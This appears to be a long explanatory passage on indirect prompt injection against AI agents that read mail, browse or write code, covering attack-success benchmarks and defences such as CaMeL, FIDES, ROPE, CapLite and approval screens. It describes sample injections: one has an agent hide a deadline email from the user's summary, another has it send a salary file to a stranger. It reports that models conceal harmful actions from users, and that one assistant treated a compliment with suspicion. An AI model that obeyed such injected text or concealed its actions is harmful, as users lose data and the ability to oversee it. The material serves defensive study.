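If each attempt independently had a 4.7 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38 percent within ten attempts (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and 99 percent within a hundred (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The measured figures are lower, and the difference is largest at a hundred attempts.

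The main reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of success in 63 percent of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate is then 4.7 percent for one attempt (0.63 × 0.075), 34 percent within ten attempts (0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰)), and 63 percent within a hundred, because by then nearly all the breakable scenarios have been broken. These assumptions reproduce all three of Gray Swan's figures almost exactly. Other assumptions would too, including some in which attacks eventually succeed in the hard scenarios, so the results don't prove that 37 percent of the scenarios are safe.

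When scenarios differ in this way, the formula overestimates the chance of at least one success. Attempts on the same scenario may also not be independent, because an attacker who varies a failed idea will often fail again for the same reason.

The average can therefore understate the risk to a particular mail agent. If the agent's usual work resembles one of the breakable scenarios, the risk rises quickly with each further attack email, whereas a hundred such emails may achieve nothing if it resembles one of the others. The agent's owner has no easy way of knowing which case applies.

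### A competition in which the user must not notice

Gray Swan collects new attacks by holding public competitions, with support from AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3 percent) succeeded.

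To win, an attacker usually needed an injection that made the agent take a specified harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. A marketing message in the inbox contains an injection telling the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

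In most scenarios, ordinary code checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model scored how well the answer concealed it. The call would still have appeared in the agent's logs, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these are too long and complicated for most people to inspect. Concealment could also help explain why so few victims have come forward, since a user who receives a plausible summary has no reason to suspect an attack.

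Every model failed some of the time. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These rates count only harmful actions that the model also concealed from the user, so they are lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and concealed it well enough in about 53 percent of those cases, which gives the 8.5 percent. Opus 4.5 concealed only about 24 percent of its harmful actions, so it must have taken them in roughly 2 percent of attempts, four times its headline rate. Users are better off when the agent's answer reveals the attack, but they still cannot get back a contract that the agent has sent to a stranger.

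Other conditions favoured the attackers. They could see the conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger, whereas a stranger sending an email would have to guess both. But they had only a single turn and could not follow up after the agent answered. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

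The team then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Of these, the 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked against the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus 4.5. One family of 63 almost identical texts had succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Hiding which model an agent uses is therefore only weak protection.

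In the reruns on Claude and GPT models, an attack that had worked once worked again at least half the time. If every attempt had the same 0.5 percent chance of success, almost none of the reruns would have worked. Apparently a few attacks work often while most never work. An attacker can test emails on a private account with the same model and send only one that works, so the average success rate understates the danger from attackers who do this.

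More capable models were not reliably more resistant. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, was weak and could easily have arisen by chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent on that test, but attacks succeeded in 8.5 percent of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 percent against Kimi K2. The team concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability.

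Gemini 2.5 Pro finished last among the 13, although Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) had called Gemini 2.5 "our most secure model family to date". That claim could well have been true, because it compared Gemini 2.5 with Google's own earlier models. The attacks in the rerun worked 45 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

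### The Gray Swan benchmark in 2026

Gray Swan turns attacks from its competitions into a benchmark for new models. It removes duplicates, selects attacks that work on several models, and estimates the chance that at least one attack succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts at a scenario.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5. The rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0 percent, as Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) noted. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, which is more often than 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5.

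Opus 5's 2.0 percent and Opus 4.5's 33.6 percent come from different benchmarks, with different scenarios, attacks and numbers of attempts, so they do not show that the risk fell by a factor of 17 in eight months. It is fairer to compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model, which had a rate of 5.5 percent on the July benchmark.

Gray Swan has since enlarged the benchmark. The September results in this table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests.

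| Model | Success within 15 attempts, July edition | Success within 15 attempts, September results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

Opus 5's rate more than doubled between the two editions, although the model was the same. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. It had also started testing its models with filters that pass some requests to an older model, though it found that this had no effect on robustness on this benchmark. A buyer who compared one vendor's July figure with another's September figure could rank two models in the wrong order.

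Even within the September column, the comparison is imperfect. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, while OpenAI says its version of Astra had safeguards enabled. The two companies also report slightly different numbers of attacks, 1,804 and 1,810.

New models also have an advantage. Participants write their attacks for the models in the competition, so those models do worse on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic therefore now reports results only for models that were not in the competitions. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that nobody wrote these attacks specifically for Fable 5.1.

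Fable 5.1's score is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1 percent when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.3 percent in coding and 0.0 percent in tool use. The tool-use result is the most relevant to an agent that reads mail and calendars through connectors.

OpenAI dropped its "Connectors" test because recent models did too well on it for the results to be informative, so it gives no separate connector figure for Astra. On its current tests of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests use GPT-Red, which OpenAI also trained Astra against, so the external benchmark is better evidence of how well Astra would resist unfamiliar attacks.

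Most ChatGPT users also get a less resistant model than Astra. Since October 2026, paying customers have used GPT-6 Sol and others GPT-6 Luna. 鲍 reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 percent of indirect injections and GPT-6 Luna 95.80 percent. Attacks therefore succeeded against GPT-6 Sol 2.9 percent of the time, nearly 14 times as often as against Astra. All three models resisted almost all direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found a similar gap between direct and indirect attacks in the previous generation's results.

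A model's resistance can vary greatly with the setting. In another OpenAI test, an agent doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board with posts encouraging it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52 percent of runs, though it had resisted 96 percent of attacks in the indirect injection tests. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message board to provoke this behaviour, so the rate is not typical. Astra sometimes interacted with the board but did not follow the instructions in any run.

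### Attackers who practise on the test

Anthropic also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its earlier attempts. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against older Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against the new ones. In September, Anthropic published results for a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning turned on:

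| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

These probes of the model's internal activations considerably reduced the share of successful attempts for three of the four models. But Shade still succeeded in at least 35 of the 40 scenarios against every model, because it had 200 attempts at each scenario.

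Nine out of ten single attempts worked here, whereas on the fixed benchmark attackers beat Opus 5 in fewer than one case in twenty, even with 15 attempts. Anthropic regards these conditions as much more favourable to the attacker than real ones, because a criminal cannot normally practise on the exact task the victim's agent will perform. This is true of most mailboxes, but some tasks, such as summarising the latest mail, are so predictable that an attacker can set up a close copy in the same commercial product and practise on that.

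In the Fable 5.1 test, the older Opus 4.8 answered about 64 percent of requests. Anthropic runs a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests, and when a request triggers it, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5.1. Every successful attack was on an Opus 4.8 response, so none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

That result is impressive, but Shade had trained on earlier Claude models and had no chance to adapt to this one. The filter may also have diverted many of the most harmful attacks, leaving Fable 5.1 with easier ones. Customers who chose the newer model were not guaranteed its resistance, which matters more to them than which model was at fault. A safeguard against one kind of misuse had made the product easier to attack in another way, and Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

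Models have become much more resistant in computer use, which was once a particularly weak area. In February 2026, a single attack on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface worked 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards, and 78.6 percent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, according to VentureBeat. In September, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 2,800 attempts, in two different scenarios out of 14. The attacker may have changed between the two tests, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

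In the browser, the best results still depend on software around the model. As The Decoder pointed out, Opus 5 resisted every attack in the results Anthropic reported in July only with Auto Mode on. Auto Mode combines the probes with a second check that can block dangerous tool calls. Without it, the attack success rate was 3.7 percent. In the September test, which had 110 environments, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.6 percent of attempts without safeguards and in none with Auto Mode.

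All these results are for specific model versions. Anthropic has since released a newer model, announced on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*, Google has offered Gemini 4 Argon with real-time screening to developers since 13 October. No comparable injection rate for Gemini 4 appears to be public.

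A new release may not be more resistant than the one before. On an earlier version of Shade's coding test, attacks succeeded in 9.3 percent of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.7 percent against the older Opus 5. Fable 5.1's higher rate was again due to the switch to Opus 4.8. A company that changes its agent's model therefore needs to check the new version's results and find out whether another model sometimes answers in its place.

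### Six thousand emails to one assistant

The tests described so far took place in simulated environments. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an experiment with a real mailbox. Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant, Fiu, and try to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. Its only special protection was a few lines of instructions telling it never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data out because of something in an email.

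More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, impersonating administrators, inventing security incidents and writing in several languages, but the secret never leaked. At the 0.5 percent success rate measured for Opus 4.5 in the competition, about 30 of 6,000 attempts would have succeeded. Opus 4.6 may have been more resistant than its predecessor, but the conditions were also very different.

Irarrázaval had told Fiu not to reply to emails, because answering them all would have cost too much. Fiu was still able to reply, so an attacker had to persuade it to break that rule as well as reveal the secret. Most senders also got no response they could learn from. Irarrázaval considers an exchange of 20 emails more dangerous than 20 separate attempts, and the challenge hardly tested such exchanges.

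Fiu also had more evidence of an attack than an agent normally would. At first it processed emails in batches, and an obvious attack at the start of a batch made it more cautious about the rest. Irarrázaval then changed the software so that Fiu read each email in a fresh context, but by about the 500th email it had written in its memory that the volume of messages suggested a coordinated security exercise. An ordinary mailbox might receive one injection among thousands of harmless messages, with no such warning.

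The attackers' goal was also easy to recognise, because they all wanted the contents of one file, and Fiu's instructions named that file. The competition injection that marked an email as read would not have broken any of Fiu's rules, and neither would a request to put a fraudulent invoice at the top of a summary.

Irarrázaval did not test weaker models, and the challenge did not measure how well Fiu handled legitimate mail. One reply suggests that Fiu's caution could cause problems with such mail. When someone sent a screenshot congratulating it on the challenge's popularity, Fiu answered that the compliment might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information. That was sensible in a hacking contest, but a customer who received the same reply from a company's assistant might reasonably be offended.

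The experiment is good evidence that a strong model with simple instructions can withstand many mostly improvised attacks on an obvious secret. It made Irarrázaval less worried about prompt injection, although he still would not give an agent unlimited permissions.

A dedicated expert can break an agent that resisted every attack in earlier testing. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that a coding agent had an attack success rate of 0.00 percent in a test its developer commissioned, but that a researcher's targeted attack later succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small sample.

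In Gray Swan's competition, too, a small number of participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and each of the four most widely effective families of attack came from a single person. Thousands of failed emails from a crowd are therefore weak evidence about what one skilled attacker could do with time to prepare.

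## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Even the most resistant models occasionally follow an injection, so designers also need to limit the harm this can cause. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps refunds to limit the loss when a lie succeeds.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's mail and to reply to a colleague, Priya, that Thursday's meeting still works. One of the twelve new messages is from a stranger and asks the agent to send the staff salary file to an outside address. The detector has missed this message and the model is ready to comply, so whether the file is sent depends on the software around the model.

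### Permissions

"Least privilege" means giving a program only the access its task needs. Agents often have more. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. For example, a mail connector's credential might allow reading, sending and deleting when a user wants only one summary and one reply.

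With read-only access, the agent can write the summary and suggest a reply, but the user has to send it. The agent cannot email the salary file to anyone, though it might still leak the file through a web request if it can make one.

A rule against outside recipients works better for this request. The reply reaches Priya, and the mail software blocks the stranger's address. But the rule also prevents the agent from answering customers or suppliers. It would not have stopped the invoice fraud that Sublime found, because the forwarding address was inside the company.

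A developer can also split the work between an agent that reads the mailbox but cannot send and another that sends but never sees the mail. This protects the user only if the attacker's text does not pass from the first agent to the second. In Gemini, such text did get through when the calendar agent reported event titles to the central model. Here the sending agent needs only Priya's address from the mailbox, because the user has already said what the reply should be. If it had to answer a question in Priya's email, it would need some of that email's content.

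Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a general rule for such choices. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also covers sabotage, such as deleting a calendar. An agent that needs all three properties should not act without human approval or another reliable check.

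The user's request involves all three, so the designer has to restrict one of them:

| Property restricted | What the agent may do | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read mail only from trusted senders | The agent never sees the stranger's message, but the summary omits everyone else the user has not approved |
| B | Work without private data | There is no salary file to steal, but no real mailbox to summarise either |
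| C | Send only to trusted recipients, or after the user has checked the draft | Priya gets her reply, and the file stays put unless the user approves sending it |

Restricting C is the only practical choice for most people. The agent can still send messages, so its safety depends on who counts as a trusted recipient.

Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration during a session if the change breaks the attacker's chain. Here, the agent could reply to Priya before opening any mail, then lose its ability to send or change anything while it writes the summary. The stranger's message would reach the model too late to cause a harmful action. This order works only because the reply doesn't depend on the day's mail.

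Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent misinformation in the agent's answer and that a user may approve a harmful action without reading it. The rule also fits poorly with background agents, because nobody is there to supervise them.

### Safe Url

OpenAI's Safe Url guards against web addresses that carry private data to an attacker's server. Allowing only well-known websites would not solve this, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. In EchoLeak, an approved Microsoft service passed the data on in a similar way. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address against an index of public addresses, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. An address in that index is unlikely to contain the user's private data.

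If the address is in the index, the agent loads it automatically. If not, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. In its March article, OpenAI says the software either shows the user the information that would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. The same mechanism applies to page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research.

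If the stranger asked the agent to open a web address containing the salary figures, that address would not be in the index, so the agent could not load it silently. But if the stranger asked the agent to email the file, there would be no web address to check. Safe Url also hinders harmless work, since a private link to a shared document is unlikely to be in a public index.

OpenAI promises only to prevent data from leaking unnoticed through a web address. A page that passes the check may still contain malicious instructions. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, argues that limited leakage remains possible and that the protection depends on OpenAI's developers applying it everywhere.

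### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control software records where each piece of data came from, checks every action against those records, and blocks actions that the data's origin does not permit. It doesn't have to detect an injection, because its records usually show that an email came from outside even if the model fails to keep track of the source.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the software combines several pieces, for example in the model's context window, their labels combine too:

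- The result is trusted only if every piece is trusted.
- Someone may read the result only if they may read every piece. In set notation, readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Before a tool call runs, ordinary code can check it against two rules. An action with consequences may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced it, and information may go only to people allowed to read it. Sending the salary file to the stranger breaks both rules, because the stranger's email was in the context window when the model issued the call, and the stranger is not among the file's permitted readers.

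But the first rule also blocks the reply to Priya if the agent has already read the day's mail. When Costa and colleagues added such rules to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, the share of office tasks it completed fell from 75 to 37 percent. On tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program, the share fell from 93 to 20 percent.

The second rule can be too strict as well. If only the sender and recipients are allowed to read each email, the user may be the only person allowed to read all twelve. The software would then block the summary from being sent to Priya, even if the user asked to send it to her. A designer can keep the first rule and drop the second, on the assumption that the user intended any action free of untrusted influence.

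CaMeL, FIDES, ROPE and CapLite try in different ways to stop one stranger's email from blocking the rest of the task.

### CaMeL and the plan made in advance

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses a language model that sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the mail, to write a short program. For this request, the program would do roughly the following:

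1. Fetch today's mail.
2. Give it to a second model, which has no tools, to summarise.
3. Look up Priya's address.
4. Send her the reply that the user dictated.
5. Show the user the summary.

An interpreter runs the program, tracks the origin of every value, and checks a policy before each action. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), for example, uses a policy that a recipient or an amount of money must come from a trusted field. The stranger's message cannot add a step that sends the salary file, because the program is written before the second model reads the message. If a program took the recipient's address from the text of an email, the interpreter would trace the address to that text and block the send.

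The first model has to write code that handles tool results it has not seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed descriptions of each tool's output format. Someone can write these once for each set of tools, but an ordinary agent does not need them. A request to do whatever Priya's email asks is harder to handle, because the actions are unknown until the agent reads the email.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with 15 open models, 13 of them small enough to run on modest hardware. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. But when there was no attack, the agents completed 25 percent of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 59 percent without it. With one model, 68 percent of runs produced no working program. CaMeL's developers designed it mainly for large models, so part of the drop in completed tasks reflects the small models' poor programming.

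Large models don't always solve the problem, though. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with four models, including GPT-4o, on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a smaller test in which attacks succeeded 17.5 percent of the time without a defence, 7.5 percent with PromptArmor and 2.5 percent with CaMeL. The agent completed 90 percent of tasks with PromptArmor and 27.5 percent with CaMeL. The rates are all multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests about 40 cases, so the two defences may differ by only two successful attacks. On these figures, a company that can tolerate an occasional successful attack might reasonably prefer PromptArmor.

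### FIDES and hidden text

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes but hides untrusted text from the model that does the planning. When the twelve emails arrive, the software replaces each subject and body with a placeholder and stores the text elsewhere. The planning model calls an isolated model with no tools to summarise the stored text, and the software replaces the summary with a placeholder too. The planning model can then reply to Priya, because its input has included no untrusted text.

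The planning model can also open a placeholder, but its context then becomes untrusted and the rules stop it from sending anything. If the user had wanted a reply only if Priya had proposed Thursday, the planning model could have the isolated model check her email and answer only yes or no. An attacker might change that answer, but a yes or no cannot contain an instruction to send a file. Costa and colleagues did not include these restricted answers in their tests because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need them.

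By the team's count, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded against FIDES with the rules on, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the team inspected and rejected them. Hiding the text alone was not enough, since 21 attacks succeeded with the rules off.

FIDES completed 59 percent of office tasks, compared with 75 percent for an ordinary agent with no rules. Some of that gap came from the model's mistakes with placeholders. On travel tasks, FIDES completed 41 percent with GPT-4o and 68 percent with o1, a stronger model. Newer models would probably lose even fewer tasks.

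The perfect security score is partly due to how the team assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company cannot know in advance which fields attackers will use, and the rules would not cover an attack through a field it had wrongly marked as trusted.

The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers data that the agent copies directly into an action, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent books a room only when a confidential email confirms a merger, anyone who sees the booking may learn about the merger.

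### ROPE and the origin of each detail

ROPE lets the agent read everything and change its plans freely. It checks only the details that could make an action harmful, such as a recipient, a payee or a web address. Before the task begins, a language model called the router reads the user's request and trusted account information, and chooses a rule for each such detail. Ordinary code then enforces these rules, which might require, for example, that a recipient appear in the request or in an email from someone the request named.

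Ma and colleagues count the user's contact directory as trusted, so the router can look up Priya's address and allow only that one. If the stranger's message then deceives the agent into trying to send the file to the outside address, the code blocks it because no accepted source contains that address.

Rewording the message cannot change that decision. When an automated attacker adapted its injections to each defence on AgentDyn, the attack success rate against ROPE hardly changed. Another defence, DRIFT, compares the agent's actions with an expected plan and uses a language model to judge deviations. The adapted injections raised the success rate against DRIFT from 7.1 to 28.5 percent with Qwen3-235B, one of the models tested.

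Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write will never reach a detail that has an origin rule. The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The platform reports truthfully who wrote each message. Someone who has taken over Priya's account would defeat this, because their messages would carry her verified address.
- The user's own records, such as past orders, contain only values from trusted sources.
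- The list of dangerous tools and details is complete. A company that adds a connector has to update the list.

Even then, the proof covers only where a value came from, not whether the agent uses it properly. The stranger's message could make the agent put a phishing link in its reply to Priya, because her address is allowed and ROPE does not restrict the wording of a message.

Attacks on AgentDyn succeeded 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the time, depending on the model. On AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks, the rate was 3.7 to 4.6 percent. Of the 51 successful attacks across both benchmarks, 23 needed only a misleading answer to the user and 21 put harmful content in a message to a permitted recipient. In the other 7, the user had let untrusted content determine a sensitive detail.

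That last situation also explains most of the legitimate tasks that ROPE blocks. In one test, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE refused the payment because it could not distinguish the real number from one an attacker had inserted. Such cases made up 83 of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had refused an action.

The results also depend on the router, which was Claude Opus 4.8 in the main tests. With cheaper routers and GPT-4o mini as the agent, attacks succeeded up to 5.8 percent of the time, because the routers loosened rules they should have left alone. Forbidding any loosening reduced successful attacks to zero, but the agent then completed only 15 to 18 percent of tasks, compared with 37 percent under the original router.

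### CapLite and addresses from contacts

Xu and colleagues designed CapLite so that no model writes its rules. Fixed code reads the tool descriptions and identifies which details determine whom or what an action affects. The planning model must list every message to send and every change to make before the agent reads any mail. The code then allows an action only if it is on the list and each of those details exactly matches something in the user's request.

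The agent cannot send the salary file because that action was never on the list. The reply to Priya is on the list, but the user gave only her name. Her address is in the contacts, so CapLite asks the user to confirm it. If the user had typed the address, the reply would have gone out without confirmation.

*CapLite* (Alfred and Bob, 2026), a post on the Workloft website, describes a simplified gate based on the same idea. All 30 test injections succeeded without the gate, and none succeeded with it. Of 30 ordinary tasks, the gate blocked only one, in which the user had written "my work email" instead of the address. But in a separate test, it blocked all five tasks that required looking up an address in the contacts. Alfred and Bob therefore started by running the gate in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, and they plan to add a list of verified contacts.

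Such a list would make the gate more like ROPE, which already trusts the directory. The list is safe only if strangers cannot get onto it. If the mail program saved every new sender as a contact, a stranger could get onto the list by sending an ordinary message first.

In the paper's tests, none of the 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded. When the researchers removed the exact-match check in a smaller test, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When they kept the check but let the planning model add actions after reading, 53 succeeded. An attacker can sometimes reach their goal using only values the user has mentioned.

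When no attack was present, CapLite completed less than half as many tasks as an undefended agent. The main reasons were that the small models left a necessary action off the list or carried out their plan but still got the task wrong. Strict matching had a smaller effect, since removing it raised completion by only 5.6 percentage points in the smaller test.

These are the main results for each system, with completion measured when no attack was present:

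| System | Test | Attacks succeeded, undefended | Attacks succeeded, defended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, 15 open models | 16.7% | 0.1% | 59% | 25% |
| CapLite | AgentDojo, 15 open models | 16.7% | 0% | 59% | 28% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 attacks | 0 attacks | 84% | 50% |
| ROPE | AgentDyn, four models | 37–62% | 0.2–0.3% | 37–65% | 22–45% |

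The completion figures for FIDES are simple averages of its results in four settings. Only CaMeL and CapLite were tested on the same tasks with the same models. They completed similar numbers of tasks, but CapLite used about 17,000 tokens per task and CaMeL about 94,000, so CapLite would be much cheaper to run.

None of the four guarantees an honest summary. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email could make the isolated model return an empty summary, and when Xu and colleagues counted attacks, they left out an AgentDojo attack whose only goal is to put a sentence in the final answer. A false summary can also lead the user to request a harmful action. If it says that the finance department needs the salary file at a certain address, the user may ask the agent to send it there. The address is then part of the user's request, so a rule that treats the request as trusted will allow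 the file to be sent.

### Asking the user

Several of these controls fall back on asking the user, which helps only if the user can tell from the screen what is about to happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

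An approval screen for the salary file could ask only whether the agent may send an email. The user did ask for an email, so they would probably agree. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares a conventional screen like this with three fuller ones. The first adds the details of the action, the second also includes the relevant policy and a log of earlier steps, and the third links those steps to their combined consequence.

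For the mail agent, the details would be the file's name and the full outside address. The history would show that the request came from a stranger's email, not the user. The consequence would be that someone outside the company learns everyone's salary. The software should take these facts from its own records, because a description written by the misled model could repeat the attacker's explanation.

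Users may not pay attention even to a clear approval screen. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that people approve without looking.

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it would measure. During each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

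The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not damage their own projects. They were also judging computer commands, which are harder to read than an email address. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to stop asking for approval by default. Still, a mail agent that asked for approval of every message would probably create the same habit, and a careless click could send the salary file.

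Asking users for approval less often should help. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Anthropic's programming agent proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. The difference suggests they pay more attention to plans, although they may reject a plan merely because they prefer another approach. A mail agent could present its plan once, before it reads any mail, and ask again only before departing from that plan. CapLite's list of planned actions would make this easy.

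*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests two other ways to ask the user fewer questions. In one, an assistant handling an inbox and calendar asks only about actions it is unsure of. In the other, the user sets standing rules. An assistant deceived by an injected instruction may be sure of a harmful action and so not ask about it. Standing rules are therefore safer, provided ordinary code enforces them.

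Anthropic has replaced most approval requests with Auto Mode's automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic began making Auto Mode the default in most Claude apps in late October 2026, so it now applies beyond programming. But the check is a classifier, and even after improvements it missed 7 percent of deliberately malicious actions in a separate test. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.
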